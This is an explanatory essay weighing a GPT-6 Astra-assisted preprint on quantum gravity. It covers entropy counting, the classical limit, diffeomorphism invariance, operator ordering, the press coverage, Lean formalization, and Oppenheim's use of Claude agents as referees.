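Many methods give the factor of a quarter, so it does little to distinguish between them. *Sub-leading contributions to the black hole entropy in the brick wall approach* (2007) describes several that count quite different microscopic states, including fields on a fixed black hole background. None is complete. All reproduce the area law where they apply, but they seem to give different results for the next term.

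A match is more convincing when the calculation could easily have given another answer. Strominger and Vafa counted their states without using the area of a horizon, so their result could have differed from the formula by any factor. In Chandrasekaran's derivation, the boost and the disk fixed the factor of one quarter regardless of the quantum states on the light cone. The logarithmic term was a somewhat harder test, but it used the same curvature term as Sen's calculation.

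The agreement supports the claim that the preprint's rules for cutting and gluing diamonds are compatible with established low-energy gravity. To support the new Hilbert space as well, someone would have to count the light-cone states at a given area whose clock readings lie below the cap, and get e^(A/(4Għ)) without using the disk.

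## Does the theory recover Einstein's equations and their symmetry?

Chandrasekaran starts from the action of general relativity, but that does not guarantee that general relativity returns when quantum effects are small. For a single particle, the return to classical behavior is nearly inevitable. Suppose a particle feels a force −kx³, and its position has an average x̄ and a symmetric spread σ. The average force is then −k(x̄³ + 3x̄σ²). With x̄ = 1 and σ = 0.1, this differs from the classical force by 3%, and the difference disappears as the spread shrinks. But a field has infinitely many variables, and infinitely many small corrections can add up to a large one. Quantum effects can also break a symmetry on which the classical equations depend.

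Oppenheim therefore includes recovering general relativity among his three checks for any new theory. He notes that this has long been the main open problem even in loop quantum gravity, where smooth spacetime has to emerge from discrete networks. Chandrasekaran's variables describe smooth light cones from the start, so it is easy to write down a state that resembles a classical spacetime, but harder to show that the state keeps resembling one as it evolves.

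### The classical limit

The derivation, in Section 6 of the later version, begins with a coherent state. For a mass on a spring, this is a Gaussian wave packet that is narrow in both position and momentum. The derivation uses one packet for each pair of variables on the incoming light cone, and their centres describe a smooth classical geometry. As ħ goes to zero with the centres fixed, the variance of each variable shrinks in proportion to ħ. Commutators turn into Poisson brackets, so the averages follow the classical path that the Hamiltonian generates.

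Chandrasekaran then shows that this path is a solution of Einstein's equations, using a rule about amplitudes. One can calculate an amplitude with a path integral, which sums over all possible fields inside the region, so shifting those fields while leaving the boundary alone must not change any amplitude. For a narrow packet, a shift that changes the action by ΔI contributes a phase e^(iΔI/ħ). The rule requires this phase to be 1 for shifts of every size, so a small shift cannot change the action at all. Classical solutions are exactly the fields with this property, and for the action of general relativity they obey

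R_ab − ½Rg_ab + Λg_ab = 0,

where R is the trace of the Ricci tensor R_ab. Taking the trace of the whole equation gives R = 4Λ, which turns it back into R_ab = Λg_ab.

Einstein's action is thus part of the rule, which is one of the defining relations of Chandrasekaran's algebra of observables. The derivation is useful only if it shows that quantization does not spoil the equations, and for that it needs several assumptions:

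- The incoming state is coherent. A superposition of two very different geometries need not follow any single spacetime.
- The packets stay narrow for as long as one follows them.
- The observables are averages over regions of fixed size, much larger than the Planck length. This is where the low-energy limit comes in.
- The Hamiltonian exists as an operator, and its commutators match the classical brackets up to terms of order ħ².

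### What one loop adds

Working "to one loop" means keeping the first correction in ħ. This correction arises because Einstein's equations are nonlinear, so an average of solutions is generally not a solution. For example, the points (1, 1) and (3, 9) lie on the curve y = x², but their average, (2, 5), lies above it by 1, the variance of the two x-values.

Each small change in the incoming data likewise leads to an exact solution of Einstein's equations. Averaging over the changes that the quantum state allows gives a metric ḡ that satisfies

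G_ab[ḡ] + Λḡ_ab = −⟨E⁽²⁾_ab[h,h]⟩,

up to terms of order ħ². G_ab stands for R_ab − ½Rg_ab, h is the fluctuation of the metric, and E⁽²⁾ is the part of the left-hand side that is quadratic in h. The right-hand side acts as the energy and momentum of quantum ripples, which curve spacetime even though their average height is zero. Chandrasekaran checks that it obeys the conservation law that Einstein's equations demand of any source. Apart from the effect of changed starting data, only ripples in an event's causal past influence the metric there.

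For a black hole of one solar mass, the correction relative to the classical curvature is roughly the Planck area divided by the square of the horizon's radius, or 3 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Physicists can also calculate it without a new theory. The infinities of the usual expansion begin only at two loops, so a one-loop result does not test whether the preprint has removed them. In Appendix D.1, Chandrasekaran finds that the one-loop calculation agrees with the standard one for general relativity, which is a useful check on the choice of variables.

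Assuming fixed averaging regions hides a more serious problem. The Hamiltonian depends on the lapse, which measures how far a slice advances in each step of time. On a light cone, the lapse at v is the lapse at the corner multiplied by e^(Ξ(v) − Ξ(1)), so it depends on the focusing. Mogni's theorem for the linearized theory therefore matters here too. The minimum focusing grows as the square of the resolution, so making ħ a million times smaller raises the resolution at which focusing becomes important only a thousandfold.

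In Section 6, ħ goes to zero at fixed resolution, so the effect vanishes and Einstein's equations return. If all wavelengths are included first, the focusing is infinite for every nonzero ħ, and the lapse away from the corner falls to zero, leaving no classical spacetime to recover. The full theory may avoid this, as Chandrasekaran expects, but Section 6 does not show it. The derivation is convincing for a theory with finite resolution, even if that resolution is almost as fine as the Planck length, but not yet for the preprint's continuum theory.

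### Is there a Hamiltonian operator?

Oppenheim objects that the argument for the classical limit relies on a Hamiltonian operator "that it never constructs". The preprint does contain a classical Hamiltonian, and equation (3.53b) of the later version gives its general form. For a stretch of light cone between two cross-sections, equation (3.54) gives the energy as a difference between terms at the two ends. Each term is the area multiplied by a rate at which the local frame changes, minus a contribution from angular momentum. Integrating the constraints along the rays gives the remaining quantities in the formula.

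Weyl ordering turns this function into an operator by replacing each product with the average over all orderings of its factors, so q²p becomes (qqp + qpq + pqq)/3. This rule is well defined for finitely many wave variables, although using it would require solving the constraints numerically.

But a recipe does not by itself provide an operator that generates time evolution. In Appendix C.2, Chandrasekaran writes the evolution operator explicitly for Hamiltonians that are bounded (their possible values lie within a finite range) and self-adjoint. Even the kinetic energy of a single particle, p²/2m, is unbounded. Many unbounded Hamiltonians still determine the evolution, but some need an extra rule. For example, a classical particle in the potential −x⁴ reaches infinity in a finite time, and its quantum Hamiltonian does not determine the evolution without a rule for what happens at infinity.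 A similar problem could arise in gravity, because waves that focus strongly enough can collapse into a singularity in a finite time.

Chandrasekaran mostly avoids the problem by working with an abstract algebra that contains a unitary element for every permitted change of the action. Time evolution is one of these elements, so it preserves probabilities by definition. This works only if the gravitational Hamiltonian is a permitted change and if actual operators on a Hilbert space can satisfy the algebra's rules with that Hamiltonian included. Chandrasekaran states the first condition without proving it for gravity, and the explicit operators in Appendix C.2 do not settle the second. Oppenheim is therefore right about the continuum theory, although he does not indicate how much of the Hamiltonian the preprint specifies.

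### Two ways of slicing a region

Suppose a slice of space has a left half and a right half. One can push the left half a microsecond into the future and then the right, or start with the right. Both orders end on the same slice, so by diffeomorphism invariance they must lead to the same physics. But in a quantum theory, they could produce different states, or states that differ by a phase. Even a phase difference would matter if the two states interfered.

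Section 4.2 of the later version compares two such slicings, which agree near the boundary and near any source that disturbs the field. Each set of values of the reduced variables corresponds to one classical solution, which supplies the data on both slices. Chandrasekaran calculates the action of the region between the slices and finds that the two Hamiltonians differ by dc/dt, where c depends on time but not on the gravitational field. Because dc/dt is a plain number, it commutes with every operator and can change only the phase of the final state. If c rises by 0.3ħ in total, the phase factor is e^(−0.3i). The boundary terms in the action contribute a factor of e^(0.3i), which cancels it.

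The two slicings therefore prepare the same state, including its phase, and the argument does not rely on an expansion in G. It does take the evolution operator as given, and it leaves out large diffeomorphisms, which are relabellings that one cannot build up from small ones. Adding a number to the Hamiltonian has the same effect however its other terms are ordered, so the argument works for many orderings. Chandrasekaran acknowledges this in Section 7.3, noting that diffeomorphism invariance helps less in choosing an ordering than one might have hoped.

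### The axioms of Appendix E

Appendix E works in the opposite direction. It starts with amplitudes for closed spacetimes, in which gluing has left no open boundary, and asks what they must satisfy for a Hilbert space to exist behind them. There are five conditions:

- Relabelling points or moving an intermediate cut does not change an amplitude.
- Reversing a spacetime in time turns its amplitude into the complex conjugate, and no state has a negative squared length.
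- The amplitude for two separate spacetimes is the product of their amplitudes.
- Time evolution is continuous and unitary.
- Energies have a lower limit, and the trace over any bounded range of energies is finite.

Chandrasekaran shows that these conditions are equivalent to an earlier set of axioms in imaginary time, provided that a certain thermal trace is finite.

Oppenheim objects that the preprint imposes diffeomorphism invariance as an axiom without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. The axioms are consistent, because a theory that assigns amplitude 1 to every closed spacetime satisfies all five. But that theory has only one quantum state, which has zero energy and never changes, so the axioms are far too weak to single out gravity.

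Oppenheim needs a proof that amplitudes built from Einstein's action satisfy these conditions, but does not find one. The slicing argument covers part of the first condition, so it is unfair to say that the preprint "simply imposes" the symmetry. But the argument assumes that the evolution exists, and the finiteness condition for a causal diamond depends on the disputed counting proof. Diffeomorphism invariance is plausible in Chandrasekaran's theory, but the theory is incomplete, so no one can prove it yet.

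### Solving the constraints before or after quantizing

Chandrasekaran solves the constraints in the classical theory and quantizes the variables that remain, a method called reduced phase space quantization. In Dirac quantization, one instead quantizes all the original variables and then keeps only the states that the constraint operators send to zero.

The two methods can disagree even for one particle moving in a plane with its angular momentum about the origin constrained to be zero. Classically, the particle can then move only towards or away from the origin, and its kinetic energy is p_r²/2m, where r is its distance from the origin and p_r its radial momentum. Quantizing this expression directly adds no further terms. Dirac's method starts with wavefunctions on the whole plane and keeps those that depend only on r. When these are rescaled so that their squared magnitude gives the probability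 per unit of r, their kinetic energy contains an extra term, −ħ²/(8mr²). For an electron 0.1 nanometres from the origin, this is −0.95 electronvolts, enough to change its energy levels. The term vanishes as ħ goes to zero, so a correct classical limit cannot show which method is right.

In gravity there is a further complication. The constraints on a light cone include the Raychaudhuri equation, which generates relabellings of the points along each ray. Classically, combining two relabellings gives another. In the quantum theory, Chandrasekaran remarks, their algebra can acquire an additional number, the Virasoro central charge c. If L_n denotes the generator of the nth pattern of relabelling, one of the relations is

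L₂L₋₂ − L₋₂L₂ = 4L₀ + c/2.

A state that every L_n sends to zero would give 0 = c/2, so such a state can exist only if c = 0. One possible remedy is to use the dressing time as a quantum reference frame when ordering the operators. Chandrasekaran mentions this remedy but does not need it.

The reduced theory removes the constraints before quantization, so this number cannot appear. The agreement between slicings in Section 4.2 therefore does not settle whether Dirac's method would run into problems. Ciambelli, Freidel and Leigh had warned that solving the constraints early may hide such terms. Oppenheim sees good reasons to expect the two methods to disagree, and criticizes the preprint for not checking.

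In Section 7.4 of the later version, Chandrasekaran checks one constraint, the requirement that applying the same boost to both sides of a corner changes nothing. The check allows the two sides to have different areas and averages over all such boosts. The phases cancel and the overlap is zero unless the areas are equal, in which case every phase is 1, so the result is the same as matching the areas before quantizing. This works because boosts combine in the same way in every spacetime. For example, rapidities of 0.5 and 0.3 always add up to 0.8. But pushing a slice forward in two places gives results that differ, depending on the order, by a sideways displacement that depends on the metric. The theorem that justifies averaging over boosts therefore does not apply to deformations of a slice, and Chandrasekaran leaves this case open.

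Dirac's method also leads to the problem of time. One of the constraints requires the Hamiltonian to give zero when it acts on the quantum state. Since the Hamiltonian generates change in time, nothing seems to evolve. Chandrasekaran avoids this by describing a region relative to its boundary. When the constraints are satisfied, the Hamiltonian reduces to a boundary term, which need not be zero. The gravitational clock supplies a measure of size from the field itself. A closed universe as a whole has no outer boundary to use in this way.

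### What Chandrasekaran leaves open

Section 7 of the later version is about how much of the quantum theory follows from general relativity. Two operator orderings make the same predictions if a unitary map on each slice translates the states of one theory into those of the other, and these maps also translate the time evolution for every source. Nobody knows whether gluing and diffeomorphism invariance guarantee that such maps exist. Chandrasekaran lists three other problems besides the ordering and the comparison with Dirac's method.

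The Gaussian state fixes the overlaps between states at a given corner area, but Chandrasekaran has to choose how to extend it to states whose preparation passes through other areas. The choice reproduces the amplitudes that follow from the action once the constraints are solved, but it is unclear whether gluing would have required the same choice. One could compare two candidate extensions by boosting one state's preparation relative to the other's, since each intermediate area contributes its own phase.

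Another is the spectrum of the gravitational clock. If states with finite readings fill the whole space at a given area, and only finitely many have readings below any given cap, then the clock's possible readings are discrete and have no upper limit. Both conditions are in dispute.

The last is the scattering of gravitons. Chandrasekaran considers two gravitons of equal energy that collide head-on and leave at right angles to their original paths. A quarter turn swaps the incoming pair with the outgoing pair, so the symmetric and antisymmetric combinations of the two pairs cannot mix. The scattering amplitude is then half the difference between two simpler ones, the amplitudes for each combination to return to itself.

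The four-graviton scattering amplitudes are still hard to calculate, because each graviton's shear changes the lapse and therefore the Hamiltonian. With finitely many variables, a computer could solve the constraints again for each setting of the four wave packets, but it would also have to sum over excitations of all the other waves. At energies far below the Planck scale, the result must match the leading amplitude from the usual expansion of general relativity. This comparison would test the quantum dynamics much more directly than the average metric does.

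## How was the paper received, and how can such work be checked?

The preprint appeared when many people expected AI to solve famous problems. Oppenheim notes that it came soon after AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the equations of fluid flow. According to Faisal, OpenAI had announced ten days before the preprint that GPT-6 Astra led the proof behind a candidate definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles.

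Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared the preprint online. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese portal 凤凰网, Altman was grateful that OpenAI has people talented enough to solve such important problems, and Brockman called the work a step towards a deeper understanding of the universe.

On 26 November, Chundawat (2026) reported in *Stanford Researcher Proposes Quantum Gravity Framework Using AI* that the paper aims to unify general relativity with quantum mechanics. The next day, Qué! published *Un investigador de OpenAI dice haber unificado la física cuántica* (2026), whose headline reports an OpenAI researcher's claim to have unified quantum physics. The article wrongly gives the paper's length as 54 pages instead of 83. By 28 November, Qué! was reporting doubts from the Spanish blog Microsiervos, where Wicho (2026) had pointed out in *A pesar de lo que digan Venkatesa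 Chandrasekaran y GPT-6 Astra* that the result starts from an unproved assumption. On 29 November, iMagazine denied that the paper was a "theory of everything".

In one of the more careful articles, published on 28 November, Faisal usefully pointed out that only Chandrasekaran had so far run the paper's checks. But Faisal also wrote that no outside physicist had published an assessment by the afternoon of Thursday, 26 November, the day Oppenheim's essay came out.

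The essay was still in the news on 6 December, when Campos Ortiz (2026), in *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance*, quoted Oppenheim in the headline as calling the supposed breakthrough "a false claim". In the essay, Oppenheim made the weaker statement that the paper's claims "are not established". A gap in a proof leaves a claim unestablished, but showing that the claim is false requires a counterexample or a disproof. Mogni has a disproof only for the linearized theory.

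### Other specialists

Geoff Penington, of the University of California, Berkeley, raised an objection that deserves more attention than it got. According to 凤凰网, he could not find any part of the basic construction that would not work equally well for a non-renormalizable scalar field. Chandrasekaran, a former co-author of Penington's, thanks him in the acknowledgements.

One way to check the paper's argument is to try the same steps on a theory that physicists do not think exists once it includes all wavelengths. An example is a scalar field, which has a single number at each point of spacetime, as temperature does, with a term in its energy proportional to the sixth power of the field. The constant in front of that term has units, as G does, and new infinities keep appearing in the usual expansion, as they do for gravity. One can still write down the theory's classical solutions, choose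 a Gaussian state and demand that regions glue together correctly. If these steps work on paper for a theory that does not exist, they cannot prove that a quantum theory of gravity does.

Chandrasekaran could correctly answer that a scalar field on a fixed spacetime has no focusing and no gravitational clock. But the case would then depend entirely on the clock, which is the part of the argument that Mogni disputes.

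*AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a Business Insider article of 27 November, includes further opinions. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, saw no substantial progress in the paper. Hontas Farmer, a theoretical astrophysicist at Chicago State University, said that some of its ideas overlap with earlier research and that it makes no new testable predictions. The overlap is consistent with the long list of earlier papers on light cones. Most work on quantum gravity also lacks new testable predictions, so that criticism does little to distinguish this proposal from others.

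Nirmalya Kajuri, a theoretical physicist and science writer, was more favourable. Kajuri thinks the paper leaves quantum gravity unsolved but makes some progress on the theory, and that a similar paper might have attracted much less attention before the rise of AI. This seems fair, since the treatment of the classical equations has held up well so far and would have interested a few dozen specialists on its own.

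Some readers turned to AI for help. The physics blogger behind atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026) skimmed the PDF, discussed it with Anthropic's model Claude, and concluded that important issues remain before anyone can call the problem solved. Early in the conversation, which the blogger posted, Claude was asked how a causal diamond can be defined before there is a metric. It correctly explained that each classical solution has its own light cones and therefore its own diamond. But Claude's opening summary listed, among the paper's claimed results, that every sum over intermediate states converges. It did not mention that the bound behind this claim covers only the amplitude between two given states.

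In the same conversation, Claude cited a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame in which Chandrasekaran describes the human part of the work as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging the answers. This account is third-hand, but it fits the evidence from the earlier papers that Chandrasekaran supplied the starting point.

### What a proof assistant can check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, gives mathematicians a good way to check large numbers of AI-written proofs. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. Readers then only have to check that the definitions and the theorem mean what they should, without trusting the author or understanding the proof. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have long agreed on what the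 zeta function is and what the hypothesis claims about its zeros.

Oppenheim writes that physics has nothing comparable and expects more "false alarms" as a result. According to 凤凰网, an OpenAI employee known online as roon similarly conceded that only part of theoretical physics can be verified formally and that no paper can prove that a theory describes nature.

Neither the sum over all geometries of a four-dimensional region nor the Hamiltonian of the full theory has an agreed mathematical definition. Someone would have to choose definitions before the preprint's main claims could even be stated in Lean, and physicists would then argue about the choice.

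Lean could confirm both limits of Mogni's fraction N/(L + N), which is 0 when the clock scale L grows first and 1 when the resolution N does. But the disagreement is about which limit applies to a causal diamond, and Lean can't settle that because it is a question about physics.

A formal proof could even be correct but worthless. Suppose someone proves in Lean that the states below the clock's cap span a finite-dimensional space. If there are no such states, as Mogni suspects, the space contains only the zero vector and has dimension zero. Zero is finite, so Lean would accept the proof. Someone would have to notice the problem and ask for a second theorem, that the dimension is at least one.

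Approximations cause a more practical difficulty. Chandrasekaran derives the corrected Einstein equations "up to terms of order ħ²". Formalizing this in Lean would require proving an upper limit on the neglected terms, for precisely specified states and lengths of time. Physicists rarely prove such limits. They rely on experience with similar calculations, which is usually reliable but much less so in a new theory.

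Five days before the preprint appeared, Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objected to the expectation that AI would solve physics next, after mathematics. The difficulties with definitions, limits and approximations support some caution, but they have little to do with AI, since a human author working alone would face all of them.

### Which parts could be formalized?

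Mogni's theorem on focusing is a good candidate for checking because its assumptions are explicit. The theorem concerns the bracket of one polarization at two points, w and t, on the same ray. It assumes that the bracket changes sign where the points meet, with a strength of γ/(wt) for some positive γ, and that any further contribution is smooth. Under these assumptions, no state has finite focusing.

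The proof is short and needs only the uncertainty relation and one pair of shrinking packets, a smooth bump and its rescaled derivative. Writing it in Lean would take some effort because the operators are unbounded, but the ingredients are standard. A separate calculation could check that linearized gravity gives this bracket, which Mogni takes from equation (A.36) of the preprint's first version. Neither check would show whether the full theory behaves the same way.

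Formalizing the state-counting step would be useful for a different reason. Lean would require a proof that the sums over states converge, so the author would have to supply one or add convergence to the theorem's assumptions. In the simplest case, where one adds up the weights of the states, the theorem would then be that if the trace is finite, the dimension is finite. The assumption would appear in the first few lines of a Lean file, so readers would not have to find it by reading closely, as Oppenheim and Mogni did.

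The candidate definition of the Standard Model that OpenAI announced on 15 November is harder to check than pure mathematics but easier to check than a new theory of gravity. It replaces continuous spacetime with a lattice, a grid of points. On a finite grid, a theory of this kind has finitely many variables, so statements about it are ordinary mathematics. Whether the grid reproduces the known particles and forces as its spacing shrinks is a separate question, but physicists at least know what it should reproduce.

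### Claude agents as referees

Where formal proof is impossible, physicists depend on people who remember how earlier attempts failed. Oppenheim tried to automate some of this work by asking a group of Claude agents to go through the literature and list the known obstacles to canonical quantization, the general method he says the preprint follows. The agents then checked whether the preprint makes progress on each obstacle.

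| Verdict of the Claude agents | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Solved | 1 |
| Sidestepped | 7 |
| Assumed away | 6 |
| Not mentioned | 7 |
| Total | 21 |

The one solved obstacle is minor, and Oppenheim credits the solution to a standard trick. He jokes about the irony of having Anthropic's model referee OpenAI's, and links to the agents' work so that others can check it. He says he has not verified every detail, but his own knowledge of the field makes him confident that the claims are not established.

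This caveat matters because small error rates add up. If the agents judged each obstacle correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, they would get about two of the 21 wrong on average and have only an 11% chance of getting them all right. Using more agents helps less if they are copies of one model, because they may share blind spots. Three independent referees who each miss a flaw 10% of the time will all miss it once in a thousand cases, but three copies with the same blind spot could all miss it nearly 10% of the time.

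The four verdicts also differ in how much they count against the paper. Avoiding an obstacle can be legitimate, for example by solving the constraints before quantizing. A text search can easily confirm that the paper doesn't mention an obstacle, but that obstacle may not affect this construction. The six assumptions are the most damaging, and a referee has to understand the argument to judge them. The agents read the first version of the paper, and the later one adds a discussion of operator ordering and Dirac quantization, so some of the verdicts may be out of date.

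The tally is useful as a reading list for a human referee, but it means little as a score without a comparison, and Oppenheim does not give one. A respected paper on loop quantum gravity, checked against the same 21 obstacles, would be an interesting comparison, since that approach has not overcome all of them either.

The press made the tally sound more decisive than it was. 张 reported that the agents had found more than ten problems in the paper, although an obstacle the paper omits is not an error in it. 凤凰网 presented the episode as one company's AI grading the work of another's, and ended by asking readers whether they believed GPT-6 or Claude.

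Oppenheim also has a rival theory to defend. In his "postquantum" theory of gravity, spacetime stays classical and fluctuates at random as it interacts with quantum matter. If he is right, nobody needs to quantize gravity, so one would expect him to be hard on a paper that tries. He is open about the rivalry and has published a list of his theory's unsolved problems. His most important objection is that the finiteness proof assumes a finite trace. That objection does not depend on his theory, and Mogni raises it too.

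### Three quick tests

Oppenheim expects many more AI-assisted theories of quantum gravity, most of them bad. He proposes three questions that anyone can ask of a new one:

1. Does it give the right black hole entropy by counting microstates?
2. Is it diffeomorphism invariant?
3. Does it reduce to general relativity in the classical limit?

Oppenheim thinks the preprint passes none of the three tests. Anyone who claims a complete theory should be able to pass them all, but the tests are less good at telling worthless papers from serious but unfinished ones. String theorists have counted microstates only for special black holes, and the classical limit of loop quantum gravity is still an open problem. It is also unclear how the first test would apply to Oppenheim's own theory, in which spacetime has no quantum states to count.

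Some tests take time. For example, a reader has to look beyond the axioms and work through the comparison of two slicings to find the preprint's partial argument for diffeomorphism invariance.

Oppenheim, Tobias Osborne and Danielle Loader have also written *How to train your slop cannon*, a guide to some of their methods for separating sound AI-assisted work from "slop", or careless machine-made text. Oppenheim also suggests that researchers in every approach to quantum gravity publish a list of that approach's known obstacles. Such lists would make an exercise like the one with the Claude agents more reliable, because specialists would have written the questions in advance.

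### Four days instead of months

Oppenheim's essay appeared one day after the preprint. Mogni dated the technical comment 29 November, four days after the preprint, and it was on arXiv by 1 December. In ordinary peer review, an editor would probably still have been looking for referees at that point. Specialists often take weeks or months to report on a long paper, and their reports usually stay confidential. Mogni's comment was public, so anyone could check its theorems for mistakes.

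Public criticism took four days, and headlines had already begun on 26 November. It also lacks some of the controls of journal review. Referees work from a fixed text, but Chandrasekaran has revised the preprint, and some of the equation numbers in Mogni's comment no longer match it. A journal editor can also hold back a paper until its author has answered the referees, which nobody can do with a preprint.
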